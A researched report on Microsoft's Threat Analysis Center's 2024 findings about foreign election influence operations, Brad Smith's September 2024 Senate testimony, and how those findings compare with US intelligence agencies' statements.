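# Microsoft Threat Analysis Center findings in US government briefings and congressional testimony

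## What the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center is and what its reports show

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) is a Microsoft team that studies foreign governments' online influence operations. Its analysts look for imposter news sites, staged videos, networks of false accounts and hacks that feed stolen material to the press, and try to identify who is behind each one. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, MTAC published a series of reports on Russia, Iran and China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, presented its findings to the Senate Intelligence Committee on September 18, 2024, seven weeks before the election.

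The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) began as Miburo, a research company led by its founder, Clint Watts, that specialised in detecting foreign information operations. Microsoft (2022) announced on June 14, 2022 that it would buy Miburo, and the purchase closed on July 1. Miburo's researchers, who covered 16 languages according to Microsoft, joined the company's Customer Security and Trust organisation, at first under the name Digital Threat Analysis Center. Watts became general manager. He had previously been an Army infantry officer and FBI special agent, then a consultant to the FBI's counterterrorism and national security branches, according to the Council of Europe's *Clint Watts*.

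MTAC is small by Microsoft's standards, with a staff of "dozens" according to Smith's written Senate testimony, *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries* (2024). MTAC relies on a separate team, the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC), which tracks hacking. According to Microsoft, MSTIC supplies technical signals and MTAC adds the geopolitical context. For instance, if MSTIC sees an Iranian group break into a campaign adviser's mailbox, MTAC's job is to work out what the group might do with the contents.

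### Influence, interference and the federal agencies

An influence operation is an open or covert effort by a foreign government to shape what voters, candidates or parties think and do. This follows the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) definition that Microsoft Federal, the company's business unit for US government customers, quoted in a sponsored article in 2024. A staged video about a candidate is one example. Election interference is narrower: a foreign effort to disrupt the running of an election or the counting of votes, as when Russian hacktivists disrupted US election websites during the 2022 midterms. Smith did not distinguish between the two terms, and used "Iranian election interference" for propaganda sites as well as hacking. Most of what MTAC found in 2024 was influence.

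Three federal agencies shared the work on foreign influence that year:

- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped election offices prepare, for example with CISA's *Securing Election Infrastructure Against the Tactics of Foreign Malign Influence Operations* (2024), a guide that all three agencies issued, according to GMF's *Five Questions for the US Senate Intelligence Hearing on Foreign Threats* (GMF is the German Marshall Fund, a think tank).
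- The FBI investigated foreign operations and ran a Foreign Influence Task Force, with which Google's Kent Walker described working in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Foreign Threats to Elections in 2024* (2025), the official hearing record.
- ODNI coordinated the intelligence agencies' judgements through its Foreign Malign Influence Center, and had to deliver an assessment within 45 days of a federal election, as ODNI (2024) set out.

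### The five election reports

- November 8, 2023. Microsoft's *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023) starts from a quiet year: the 2022 midterms had passed without impactful operations from Russia, Iran or China, probably thanks to American countermeasures. The analysts expected no such calm in 2024. Microsoft Federal thought it might be the first presidential election in which all three countries tried at once.
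- April 17, 2024. Foreign activity had begun more slowly than in 2016 and 2020, MTAC found in Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024). Russian actors had picked up over the previous 45 days, chiefly to weaken American support for Ukraine.
- August 9, 2024. Iran had joined in. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) covers an attempt to hack a presidential campaign and four fake news sites that courted voters on both left and right. Watts's blog post on the report went up on August 8, so later documents cite it under either date.
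- September 17, 2024. After Joe Biden left the race, Russian actors struggled for a time and then turned on Kamala Harris, the main finding of Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024).
- October 23, 2024. All three countries were still active two weeks before the vote. In Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) MTAC added that Chinese accounts had moved to members of Congress and candidates below the presidential level. About two dozen of them accused Marco Rubio, the Senate Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, of corruption.

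Throughout its 2024 reports, MTAC found that AI fakes mattered less than people had feared. In April it reported that fake news stories under a stolen media logo drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video it had assessed. The analysts attributed this partly to crowds on social media, which are good at spotting a false video of a famous leader. People do worse alone, on a phone call or in a private message, and worse still when the fake is of someone they hardly know, such as a local election worker. Fake audio fooled people more often than fake video did, and adding a little AI audio to real footage worked better than inventing a whole clip.

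A direct comparison was available by October, when a Russian deepfake of Harris (a recording altered with AI) had drawn tens of thousands of views on X and a staged video with a human actor had drawn millions of impressions. Microsoft sells generative AI, so it had an interest in this conclusion, and it gave no counts for the broader April comparison. The conclusion also applies to the tools of 2024. MTAC warned in April that the software for a highly sophisticated fake in November had probably not yet reached the market, and it has since described a surge in state use of AI in the first half of 2025.

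### Actor names

Microsoft names the groups it tracks after weather. Some family names stand for a country, such as Sandstorm for Iran, Blizzard for Russia and Typhoon for China. Others stand for a type of activity, such as Flood for influence operations from any country. Microsoft explains in its reference guide that Storm with a four-digit number is a temporary label for a new or developing cluster of activity. The company keeps the number until it is highly confident of the group's origin or identity, according to CRN's *Microsoft Gives Criminal Hackers New Names Like ‘Pistachio Tempest’*.

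Microsoft changed its names for several groups during the campaign, which makes its reports awkward to compare. It called Rybar, a Russian military blogging outfit, Storm-1841 in August and Volga Flood in September.

| Name by late 2024 | Earlier or outside names | Country | Main activity in the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mint Sandstorm | Charming Kitten, APT42 | Iran | Hacking of campaign-linked accounts |
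| Cotton Sandstorm | Emennet Pasargad | Iran | Hacking combined with influence |
| Storm-2035 | none given | Iran | Fake US news sites |
| Storm-1516 | none given | Russia | Staged videos |
| Storm-1679 | none given | Russia | Videos that imitate news outlets and agencies |
| Ruza Flood | Storm-1099, Doppelganger | Russia | Forged and invented media sites |
| Volga Flood | Storm-1841, Rybar | Russia | Covert accounts on US immigration |
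| Taizi Flood | Storm-1376, Spamouflage | China | Mass posting from false accounts |

The labels are a poor guide to how much Microsoft knows about an actor. MTAC had called Storm-1516 Russia-affiliated since April, but the group still had its temporary number in October, seemingly because of doubt about who exactly runs it. Sefid Flood has a permanent family name, but the August report's list of Iranian actors gives its affiliation as "Unknown".

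### How Storm-1516 plants a story

MTAC judged Storm-1516 the most effective of the Russian groups in the first half of 2024. The group specializes in laundering invented stories, passing them through enough intermediaries to hide their origin. The April report describes this method step by step.

1. A supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist tells the story on camera. The operators post the video on a channel that they have set up for the purpose.
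2. Websites that seem to have no connection with the channel, or with one another, cover the video as news. Some are based in the Middle East and Africa. Others are English-language outlets with names such as DC Weekly and Miami Chronical (the misspelling is in the report).
3. Expatriates, Russian officials and sympathisers pass the coverage on.
4. After days or weeks, American users repeat and repost the claim, probably without knowing where it came from.

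A video from early September 2024 followed the same pattern. In it, an actor claimed that Harris had paralysed a girl in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. The story then appeared on a days-old website posing as a local San Francisco news outlet. In another video later that month, a man dressed as a park ranger accused Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. The video was the only upload on its YouTube channel. A correspondent for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, then promoted the story with a link to a website that had carried earlier Storm-1516 material.

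MTAC thought most of these videos were plainly scripted and unconvincing. Their strength comes from the thin supporting evidence around them. A reader who searches for the claim finds a video, an article and a string of posts that seem to back each other up. This evidence also helps investigators, because the group reuses its websites, interview format and promoters.

### What this evidence can and cannot establish

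MTAC's evidence is strongest when an attack involves Microsoft's own products. In June 2024, Mint Sandstorm took over a former senior adviser's email account and used it to send a disguised link to a high-ranking official of a presidential campaign. Smith testified that Microsoft's software blocked the message. The company could see the sender, target and timing directly, which few outside researchers could have done.

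Most of the influence material appeared on X, Telegram and YouTube, which Microsoft does not own. Attribution (judging who is behind an operation) depends much more on patterns across campaigns there. By April 2024 MTAC was tracking at least 70 Russia-affiliated sets of activity, and some of its claims are possible only because it has tracked such activity over a long period. In September it reported that Russian actors had turned together against the Democratic candidate in the last 90 days of three consecutive presidential elections, and it inferred that the top of the Kremlin was directing them. The inference is plausible, and US government disclosures that month tied Ruza Flood to Russia's Presidential Administration. But the timing alone is weak evidence for it in 2024, because Biden's withdrawal gave all of these groups a reason to change targets at the same time.

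Outsiders can check only part of this. The footnotes link to social media posts, archived pages and government documents, so a reader can confirm that a video exists and roughly how it spread. Readers cannot fully check the attribution to Storm-1516, because Microsoft did not include account logs or all the technical evidence behind its judgements.

Confidence also varies from case to case, and MTAC does not always state it. It wrote that the teams running certain Ruza Flood outlets "almost certainly" worked at the direction of ANO Dialog, a Russian state organisation. It had only "moderate confidence" that Storm-1516 made an October video accusing Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual assault, and Microsoft acknowledged that other researchers were unsure how, or how much, the footage had been manipulated. Elsewhere MTAC wrote only "MTAC assesses", without giving a confidence level.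 When Senator Angus King asked at the hearing whether companies can tell that something is of foreign origin, Smith answered "not always, but often, yes".

Motive is even harder to establish. In May 2024 an Iranian group, Peach Sandstorm, broke into a county government account in a swing state. The account had few privileges, the hackers went no further, and the break-in was part of a much wider campaign of password guessing. Microsoft said it was difficult to determine whether the break-in was related to the election. It was similarly careful about a failed attempt in June to log in to a former presidential candidate's account, because the hackers behind it routinely target senior political figures for ordinary espionage.

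The Walz video drew nearly five million views on X in less than a day, but view counts do not measure persuasion. They record how many times a post was displayed, which can include people who scrolled past, people who did not take it seriously, people abroad and the same person twice. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, noted that even viral content may leave a viewer unaffected, and concluded that foreign campaigns had achieved no measurable results in 2024 (FDD, 2024). It also cautioned that researchers may have missed operations good enough to escape detection, so there may be more activity than the known cases show, even where view counts exaggerate its effect. The figures are more useful for comparing campaigns. For example, short videos from Storm-1852, a Chinese group, reached hundreds of thousands of views, while Taizi Flood's posts against Senator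 Marsha Blackburn got almost no response from real users.

MTAC's findings reach policymakers through public reports, testimony, victim notification and private sharing. Anyone can read the reports, and Smith presented their contents to senators, who could question him. Victim notification is a direct warning to the person or organisation under attack. Microsoft alerted one Republican politician twice in 2024, for example, after Iranian hackers targeted two different accounts. Private sharing leaves the smallest public record. Microsoft lists intelligence sharing with democratic governments as part of MTAC's mission, and Smith mentioned data sharing with governments in his testimony, but neither source specifies what MTAC gave to which US agency, or when.

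## What Brad Smith told the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2024

The Senate Intelligence Committee questioned three technology executives on September 18, 2024: Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Nick Clegg of Meta. The hearing was about what American technology companies should do about foreign threats to the election. Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman, wanted to know the status of the recommendations the committee had made after investigating Russia's 2016 campaign, including that companies and the government share more information about threats. The Justice Department had also just exposed a Russian effort to spread false stories in swing states, which prompted the hearing, according to The Record's *'Iran vs. Trump, and Russia vs. Harris'* (2024). X sent nobody, although many of MTAC's examples had spread on its platform.

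Smith submitted a ten-page written statement and then spoke for a few minutes. About half of the statement describes foreign activity, much of it from MTAC's August and September reports. The rest covers Microsoft's election services, its measures against deepfakes and its requests to Congress. Warner thanked Microsoft for publishing what it knew about Russian activity. The findings came up at the hearing, but no one mentions MTAC by name in the Senate Intelligence Committee's transcript.

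### Iran, Russia and China

In writing, Smith gave a finding for each country:

- Iran had targeted candidates of both parties but was inclined to denigrate Trump's campaign, which Microsoft read as a preference for Harris. Its hackers had also broken into accounts linked to a presidential campaign.
- Russia was inclined to denigrate Harris's campaign, which Microsoft read as a preference for Trump. Smith's main examples were staged videos by Storm-1516. One from May claimed to show Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump, and some of the international press reported it as genuine. Another, from late August, showed supposed Harris supporters assaulting a Trump supporter and received at least five million impressions.
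- China was collecting intelligence and stoking discord, with no clear preference for a candidate. Its covert accounts posed mostly as conservative voters and asked followers what they thought of a candidate or a divisive issue, perhaps to learn how Americans saw it. Smith added that a state-affiliated actor based in China had attacked an organisation supporting the election in July.

In his spoken testimony, Smith shortened this to an election of "Iran versus Trump and Russia versus Harris". The line leaves out Iran's operations against Democrats and turns two tendencies into a simple contest. Senator James Lankford quoted it back to Smith later in the hearing, and The Record put a version of it in its headline.

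In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024), the intelligence agencies agreed with Smith about Russia and Iran, judging that Russia preferred Trump and Iran preferred Harris. They also wrote that China was not seeking to influence the presidential election. Smith had left more room for doubt about China, describing Chinese clips attacking the Biden administration that had been viewed hundreds of thousands of times.

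Senator Susan Collins said the committee had learned in intelligence briefings that China was concentrating on state and local races. MTAC published its findings on Chinese campaigns below the presidential level five weeks after the hearing, so on this point at least the committee did not depend on Microsoft.

### The Peach Sandstorm caveat

Smith gave only one of MTAC's reasons for caution about Peach Sandstorm's break-in at a swing-state county. He wrote that Microsoft did not know whether the targeting was related to the election, and that it was part of a large "password spray", in which hackers try a few common passwords on many accounts.

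Smith then partly undid the caveat by saying that Iran appeared to be interested in swing states for possible operations like the one it ran in 2020, when Cotton Sandstorm sent threatening emails to Florida residents in the name of the right-wing Proud Boys. Microsoft had also seen Iranian hackers target county governments in a few states before the 2022 midterms. But a password spray gets into whichever accounts have weak passwords, so a single success in a swing state is poor evidence that the hackers chose the state because it was a swing state.

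Smith left out that the account had few privileges and that the hackers had gone no further, so a senator reading the statement could easily have imagined a more serious breach. Smith did not mention the break-in aloud at the hearing, and no senator asked about it.

### Smith's judgement on AI

Smith said AI had so far been "less impactful than many had feared" as a means of interfering in elections around the world that year. He said Microsoft had "not, to date, seen impactful use of AI to influence or interfere" in the US election cycle, but did not know what foreign actors were planning for the 48 days left before the election.

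Smith did not define "impactful", and he did not limit the second claim to foreign actors. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, had pointed out that somebody used AI in robocalls during the New Hampshire primary campaign. So Smith presumably meant that AI had made little difference, which is harder to establish than whether anyone had used it.

Smith told Senator Martin Heinrich that a Russian group had that morning released an AI-enhanced video of Harris at a rally, saying things she never said. This was probably the deepfake in MTAC's October report, in which AI-generated audio has Harris say that Trump refused to "even die with dignity", a reference to the attempts to assassinate him. The X post that Microsoft cites for it went up at about 6:40 a.m. Washington time on September 18, the day of the hearing, judging by the timestamp in the post's ID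 number. Even after an RT correspondent shared it five days later, the video drew far fewer views than the staged ones, which fits Smith's judgement, though it is only one video.

The intelligence agencies published a similar view on September 23. In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) they wrote that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations" but had not revolutionised them. The risk depended on whether foreign actors could do three things:

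- get around the restrictions in many AI tools without detection
- develop sophisticated models of their own
- target and spread the material well

An ODNI official told reporters that foreign actors were behind in all three, according to The Washington Times (2024). The same article quotes MTAC's head, Clint Watts, who told a security conference earlier that month that Russian groups had gone back to small manipulations of real video.

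ODNI put more weight than Smith on what AI was already doing. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that ODNI officials named Russia as the most prolific foreign user of AI to make content about the election, and said AI helped both Russia and Iran tailor polarising material more quickly and convincingly. Four weeks later, the agencies wrote in ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024) that they expected some of the social media posts in the final stretch before the election to be AI-generated or AI-enhanced. Smith's and ODNI's views are compatible, because AI can save an influence operation time and money even if none of its fakes goes viral. A comparison of view counts, like Microsoft's, would not measure those savings.

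Walker and Clegg told the committee much the same as Smith. Their companies, like Microsoft, develop AI, so ODNI's agreement supports Smith's testimony more strongly than theirs does. All of these judgements concern only 2024.

### Detecting and removing foreign content

Senator Angus King wanted the companies to act only on foreign material, so that neither they nor the government would have to decide what is true. That approach depends on knowing where a post comes from. Smith had told King that companies can often determine this, but not always, and gave no figures. Walker was blunter when Senator Jon Ossoff asked him whether Google was mostly keeping up with covert foreign influence or could not know how much it was missing. He replied that the second was probably accurate. Ossoff did not ask Smith the same question.

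Warner had brought slides of Russian copies of Fox News and Washington Post pages, complete with real reporters' bylines. When Heinrich asked whether the companies remove such sites once they know of them, Smith said yes. He argued that the sites are counterfeits that use other companies' trademarks, so it doesn't matter whether their subject is political. This argument avoids most of the free speech problem, and Marco Rubio, the Republican vice chairman, had already agreed that such pages should come down. But it applies only to copies of real brands. An invented outlet such as Storm-1516's Miami Chronical may not infringe any trademark. When Heinrich also asked why removal took so long, Smith talked about using AI to find fakes faster but did not explain the delays.

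Collins suggested labelling posts by country, with an "R" for anything from Russia, and letting readers decide for themselves. Smith called the idea "really interesting" and turned to content credentials, metadata that records where an image or video came from. The Republican National Convention had attached them to more than 4,000 images. Credentials help an honest publisher show that a picture is genuine, but they would not mark a Russian post as Russian. Clegg later told Warner that Russian networks would not add such signals to their own material.

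Ossoff asked what would happen if a convincing fake recording of a candidate appeared shortly before the vote. Smith said that companies should have "an extraordinarily high level of confidence approaching certainty" before they act. Some of MTAC's published findings would not meet that standard. A month later, for example, MTAC attributed the Walz video with only moderate confidence, which would be enough for Microsoft to publish the finding but not to act against the video.

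Ossoff then asked about a recording that the companies could show was fake but could not trace to a foreign actor. Clegg said that Meta would label it and could also reduce its circulation. Smith also favoured labels and a public warning, but said that Microsoft did not have "the same issue in terms of a consumer platform". His answer left out LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Earlier that year, Microsoft had told Warner in a letter that LinkedIn was labelling AI-generated images and using its own models to detect fake profile photos.

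### Republican questions about who decides what is true

Rubio distinguished two cases. In the first, which he thought straightforward, a foreign government invents a story and spreads it. In the second, it amplifies an opinion that Americans already hold, such as opposition to US involvement in Ukraine. He argued that taking down the amplifiers stigmatises the people who already held that opinion, because others may then treat them as Russian assets.

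Rubio pressed Clegg on whether Meta's fact-checkers could repeat a mistake from 2020. That year, 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter suggesting that a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop looked like Russian disinformation. Facebook temporarily reduced the story's prominence, and the suspicion turned out to be wrong. Clegg said the company no longer demotes stories in that way. Senator Tom Cotton asked who would draw the line between playful and dangerous uses of AI, and doubted that fact-checkers or the government of California would be neutral.

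Almost none of this was aimed at Microsoft, but it applies to MTAC, which mainly judges who is behind a story. The laptop letter shows that experienced intelligence officers can get such a judgement wrong. MTAC's judgements are most reliable in Rubio's first kind of case, such as a Storm-1516 video with hired actors. In the second kind, its analysts can show that an account is foreign, but they cannot easily separate the account's influence from that of the Americans who agree with it.

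Cotton also questioned whether any of it mattered much. He cited the committee's own finding that Twitter users in 2016 produced more election content in about three hours than all the Russian agents combined. The comparison helps put large view counts in perspective, but a small campaign can still matter if it concentrates on the most important voters. Ossoff pointed out that Russian planning documents singled out swing states and named Georgia, his own state.

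### The last 48 hours

Smith thought the most dangerous moment would come 48 hours before the US election. He based this on Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023. Two days before that vote, he told King, a Russian group released fake audio of a conversation between a journalist and the leader of a large pro-European party. It went out on Telegram through the private account of a major Slovak official's spouse. The same day, a senior Russian official accused the United States of plotting to buy votes and steal the election, the same plot described in the fake recording.

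The timing is well supported, but Smith offered no evidence at the hearing that Russians had made the recording. The Alliance for Securing Democracy also dates it to two days before the vote, but attributes it only to "bad actors". Smith's written statement listed Slovakia among the countries where Microsoft had seen foreign activity, but did not mention the audio. He did not claim that the recording had changed the result. His warning still holds, because a fake released that late leaves little time for checking, whoever made it. But his example of the greatest danger was an AI fake, which is a little awkward because he thought AI's effect had been modest.

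Warner replied that the 48 hours after the polls closed could be just as dangerous, especially if the result was close. He asked all three companies what extra capacity they would have ready. Microsoft was already planning a situation room that would be in contact with other companies' situation rooms. In its October report, MTAC warned that Russia, Iran and China might all try to cast doubt on the outcome.

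### Three requests to Congress

Smith ended his written statement with three proposals:

1. A federal "deepfake fraud statute", under which law enforcement officials, including state attorneys general, could prosecute fraud and scams that use AI.
2. A requirement that providers of AI systems label synthetic content with state-of-the-art provenance tools.
3. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley, Chris Coons and Susan Collins. It would ban the use of AI to make materially deceptive depictions of federal candidates in political ads, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms.

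These are a poor match for what MTAC had found. None of them would cover a video staged with actors and no AI, the method that had reached the most people. The first is mainly about scams. The second would require Microsoft's competitors to do what Microsoft was already doing with images from its most popular consumer generators. Foreign operators can also ignore American law fairly safely. Warner similarly thought the state laws on AI in elections were probably not robust enough to affect foreign actors, according to The Record.

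Congress had enacted none of the three when its term ended in January 2025, and the election bill lapsed with it. At the hearing, Warner had called Congress's record on AI and social media laws "virtually zero" and complained about the companies, saying "everybody is for it in theory until you see words on the page".

### Federal agencies and other uses of MTAC's work in Congress

In his statement, Smith mentioned data sharing only in general terms, and in his answers to senators he did not name CISA, the FBI or ODNI as recipients of MTAC's findings. The only national government he named as a partner against influence operations was Moldova's, which Microsoft was helping before the country's October vote. Walker, by contrast, said Google would notify the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force of a serious fake.

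Smith did not mention such contact, but The Washington Times (2020) reported that Microsoft was one of nine organisations that met officials from the FBI, the Justice Department, ODNI and CISA in August 2020, and that the companies described the meetings as regular. Warner said at the hearing that lawsuits had since undermined the government's ability to exchange this kind of information with companies. The written answers that Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, gave to senators' follow-up questions may contain more detail. They start on page 71 of the printed hearing record, but the Government Publishing Office's online text edition leaves them out.

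MTAC's work reached Congress in other ways that year. In a letter to Warner written around the end of May, Microsoft cited MTAC's April report as evidence that Russia, China, Iran and others were exploring AI in their information operations. The letter also mentioned, under the heading of support for election officials, that Microsoft offered briefings through MTAC. In August, MTAC reported the Iranian attack on a presidential campaign. Warner and Rubio then issued a joint statement calling for better campaign cybersecurity and urging news outlets to be careful with hacked material, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

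Congress also heard intelligence from other parts of Microsoft. In June, Smith (2024) told the House Homeland Security Committee that MSTIC was the first to detect the Russian cyberattacks that opened the war in Ukraine.

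## Where Microsoft's findings and government statements meet

Five episodes from the 2024 campaign appear in both Microsoft's publications and US government documents. Microsoft was the first to publicly report four of them, and ODNI was the first to report the fifth.

| Case | Microsoft | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Mint Sandstorm's attack on a presidential campaign | August 8–9: phishing from a hacked account | August 19 and September 18: joint statements; September 27: indictment |
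| Harris hit-and-run video | September 17: made by Storm-1516 | September 23: staged by Russian actors |
| Volga Flood's "TEXASvsUSA" accounts | August 9 | Between September 17 and October 23: State Department reward notice |
| Iran's fake news sites | August 9 | October 18: FBI and CISA public warning |
| Accusation against Walz | October 23: made by Storm-1516, with moderate confidence | October 21: made by Russian actors |

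The dates show who published first and where the two sides agree, but not whether any agency relied on Microsoft. An agency can hold a finding for weeks before clearing it for release, and Microsoft and the government may have had the same source or privately alerted each other.

### The Iranian attack on the Trump campaign

After Mint Sandstorm's phishing attempt in June, Microsoft warned both the owner of the hacked account and the campaign, according to Smith. The company did not say when. In its August 8 blog post, *Iran Targeting 2024 US Election* (2024), Microsoft wrote only that it had "since notified those targeted" and did not name the campaign. Two days later, the Trump campaign disclosed that it had been hacked and blamed Iranian actors, according to ABC News' *Iranian hackers tried but failed to interest Biden's campaign*.

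On August 19, in a joint statement with the FBI and CISA, ODNI (2024) attributed "the recently reported activities to compromise former President Trump's campaign" to Iran. The agencies added that Iran had sought access to people close to both parties' campaigns. Friedman (2024) noted that the statement came after disclosures by Microsoft and Google. However, the agencies named no company, and "recently reported" could refer to the campaign's own announcement just as easily as to the companies' disclosures.

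In a second joint statement on September 18, the day Smith testified, ODNI (2024) and the other two agencies said that Iranian hackers had emailed excerpts of stolen Trump campaign material to people associated with Biden's campaign in late June and early July. The agencies had no information that any recipient had replied.

Nine days later, the Justice Department published *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* (the IRGC is Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps). Prosecutors alleged that the three men had been hacking current and former US officials, among others, since about January 2020 and had begun targeting the campaign in about May 2024. Between July 22 and August 31, they allegedly offered journalists stolen material about Trump's possible running mates.

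The indictment and Microsoft's report both describe hackers working for the IRGC who targeted a presidential campaign with phishing emails sent from accounts they had already taken over. But Microsoft blocked the email it described, while the indictment concerns accounts the hackers got into, so the stolen documents probably came from another intrusion. Microsoft summarised the indictment in its October report without saying that the defendants belonged to Mint Sandstorm.

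In its announcement, the Justice Department thanked Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Meta for "their assistance with this case". This is the clearest evidence in any of the five cases that Microsoft helped the government, but the department did not say what the help was. It may have had little to do with MTAC, since Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all run email services and investigators would have needed account records to trace the hackers. MTAC could also have supplied analysis. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, called the investigation "long-running", so the bureau presumably did not start from Microsoft's August report.

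### Warning the victims

Microsoft can warn people quickly when it sees an attack on its own systems. In August 2024 it found that Mint Sandstorm had broken into more personal accounts of people linked to a presidential candidate. Smith testified that the company quickly notified them and helped them secure the accounts. Microsoft also runs AccountGuard, a free service that alerts high-risk customers, including those involved in elections, to attacks by foreign states. By September AccountGuard protected more than 5.4 million mailboxes worldwide. People at election organisations can enrol their personal Microsoft accounts and those of close family, which a campaign's own security staff would not normally monitor.

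The FBI can sometimes tell victims what happened to their data after it was stolen. In September, a senior Trump campaign official told reporters that the bureau had told the campaign within the previous 48 hours that stolen material had gone to Biden's campaign, ABC News reported. The hackers had emailed that material more than ten weeks earlier. The September 18 statement said the FBI had learned additional details since August 19, but the agencies did not say exactly when it learned about the emails, so the delay does not necessarily mean that it withheld the information.

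It is also not publicly known whether Microsoft told the FBI about the June break-in. The agencies said in both joint statements that the FBI had been in contact with the victims, but a victim could have called the FBI without Microsoft's involvement.

### The false videos about Harris and Walz

MTAC attributed the hit-and-run video to Storm-1516 on September 17. Six days later, ODNI wrote that Russian influence actors had staged it and had also altered videos of Harris's speeches. Michigan Public (2024) noted that Microsoft had said the same about the staged video the week before. An ODNI official told reporters in the briefing that the intelligence community agreed with Microsoft's assessment, according to The Hill's *US adversaries using AI to enhance disinformation effort ahead of election* (2024).

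That is an unusually direct endorsement, though agreeing with Microsoft's finding doesn't mean relying on it. The endorsement is also narrower than Microsoft suggested in October, when it wrote that ODNI had "confirmed" its finding that Storm-1516 staged the video. ODNI had confirmed that Russians were responsible, but its written update did not name a group.

The government attributed the Walz video to Russia before Microsoft did. The video appeared on X on October 16. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) is marked "15 Days Until Election", which dates it to October 21, and an official briefed reporters the next day. Digital researchers had already linked the video to Russia, but this was the first federal confirmation, according to OPB's *Russia is behind viral disinformation targeting Walz, intelligence official says* (2024). Microsoft published its own attribution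 on October 23. Its report did not mention ODNI's judgement on Walz, perhaps because it was already finished.

ODNI cited "newly available intelligence" and its own examination of the media, and gave no confidence level. MTAC made a more specific claim, naming Storm-1516 where ODNI wrote only of Russian influence actors. This may be why MTAC's "moderate confidence" seems weaker, since an analyst could be sure that a video was Russian and still be unsure which Russian group had made it.

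Microsoft's blog post omitted this caution and listed the Walz video among the efforts of "Russian operatives" (Microsoft, 2024). Someone briefing a senator from the post alone would have thought the company was more certain than it was.

The agreement on these two videos is also not fully independent. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that an intelligence official said the Walz video, like the hit-and-run video, fitted a Russian pattern of staged videos in which someone speaks directly to the camera. MTAC uses much the same reasoning. If both teams compare the same public videos with the same earlier cases, they can make the same mistake. ODNI's new intelligence on Walz is therefore stronger confirmation than its review of the footage, but outsiders cannot examine that intelligence.

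### Rybar and the October 18 warning

For the other two cases, the evidence of a match comes from Microsoft's own October report. Microsoft wrote that the State Department had offered a reward for information on several people behind Rybar, which Microsoft calls Volga Flood, and that the notice mentioned the "TEXASvsUSA" accounts. MTAC had described these accounts in August. According to Microsoft, Rybar created them on Telegram and X in early 2024, used them to call for mobilisation and violence, and offered users money for content.

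MTAC may well have been the first to publicly connect the accounts with Rybar. But anyone could read the accounts, and the State Department seems to have had its own information about the people involved. In its September report, Microsoft had named only one of Rybar's leaders, Mikhail Zvinchuk, whom the EU had already sanctioned.

On October 18 the FBI and CISA warned voters about foreign disinformation in the last days of the campaign. In the warning, Microsoft recognised the Iranian news sites from its August report and the Russian operation it calls Ruza Flood. Mandiant, a security company, had already written about one of the Iranian sites in 2022, and the Justice Department had itself exposed much of Ruza Flood's work in early September, so the agencies could have written the warning without Microsoft's help.

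### A Microsoft label at the May hearing

Microsoft's influence is easier to see in what Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee on May 15, 2024, four months before Smith testified. The committee questioned her alongside Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, and Larissa Knapp of the FBI. The transcript is in the committee's *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (2025).

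Rubio asked who would tell the public about a convincing fake. Haines cited a video from that morning's news in which a supposed whistleblower described a CIA-backed troll farm in Ukraine that was meddling in the US election. She said the claim was false and that "we think" the video came from "Storm 1516", a Russian-affiliated group. The CIA had already denied the claim.

The name was Microsoft's, and MTAC had used it publicly since April, but none of the speakers mentioned the company. Haines was discussing a news article, so she may have picked up the name there rather than from a Microsoft briefing. Either way, the head of US intelligence was using a company's classification to explain a Russian operation to senators.

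### Who told whom

The May hearing showed fairly clearly how information went from the government to companies. Haines said that if the intelligence agencies learned, for example, that China was running certain social media accounts, they passed this on and the FBI gave it to the companies. Knapp said the information was sometimes "as simple as an internet protocol address, an email address, or a phone number". The companies then decided what to do.

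Warnings to other people went through the notification framework, through which several agencies decide whom to tell about a foreign operation and whether to tell the public. In her written statement in *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections*, Knapp (2024) wrote that ODNI led the framework and that recipients included the private sector. Haines said most notifications were not public. Election leads from several agencies met twice a week to consider new ones, according to CyberScoop, and ODNI had offered briefings to both presidential campaigns. Officials would not say whether the campaigns had accepted.

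Senator King called the framework "a bureaucratic nightmare" and said a warning in February about a November election would be useless. Haines replied that the group could speed up and decide within 48 hours. Microsoft doesn't need agencies to agree before it publishes, which may partly explain its six-day lead on the hit-and-run video.

Easterly told the committee that CISA sent weekly reports on security weaknesses to nearly a thousand election organisations and was working with generative AI companies on threats to elections. She did not describe any arrangement for receiving findings from MTAC.

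Much less is known about information going the other way. Smith's reference to sharing data with governments and the Justice Department's thanks show that Microsoft did share something. They leave several practical questions open:

- whether MTAC gave agencies its reports, or the technical evidence behind them, before publication
- whether it dealt with ODNI and CISA directly or only through the FBI
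- whether federal tips led MTAC to any of the accounts it later exposed

The last of these affects how strong the five cases are as evidence. If the FBI had pointed Microsoft towards an account and ODNI later agreed with Microsoft about it, the two judgements would not be independent.

### *Murthy v. Missouri* and the 2024 rules

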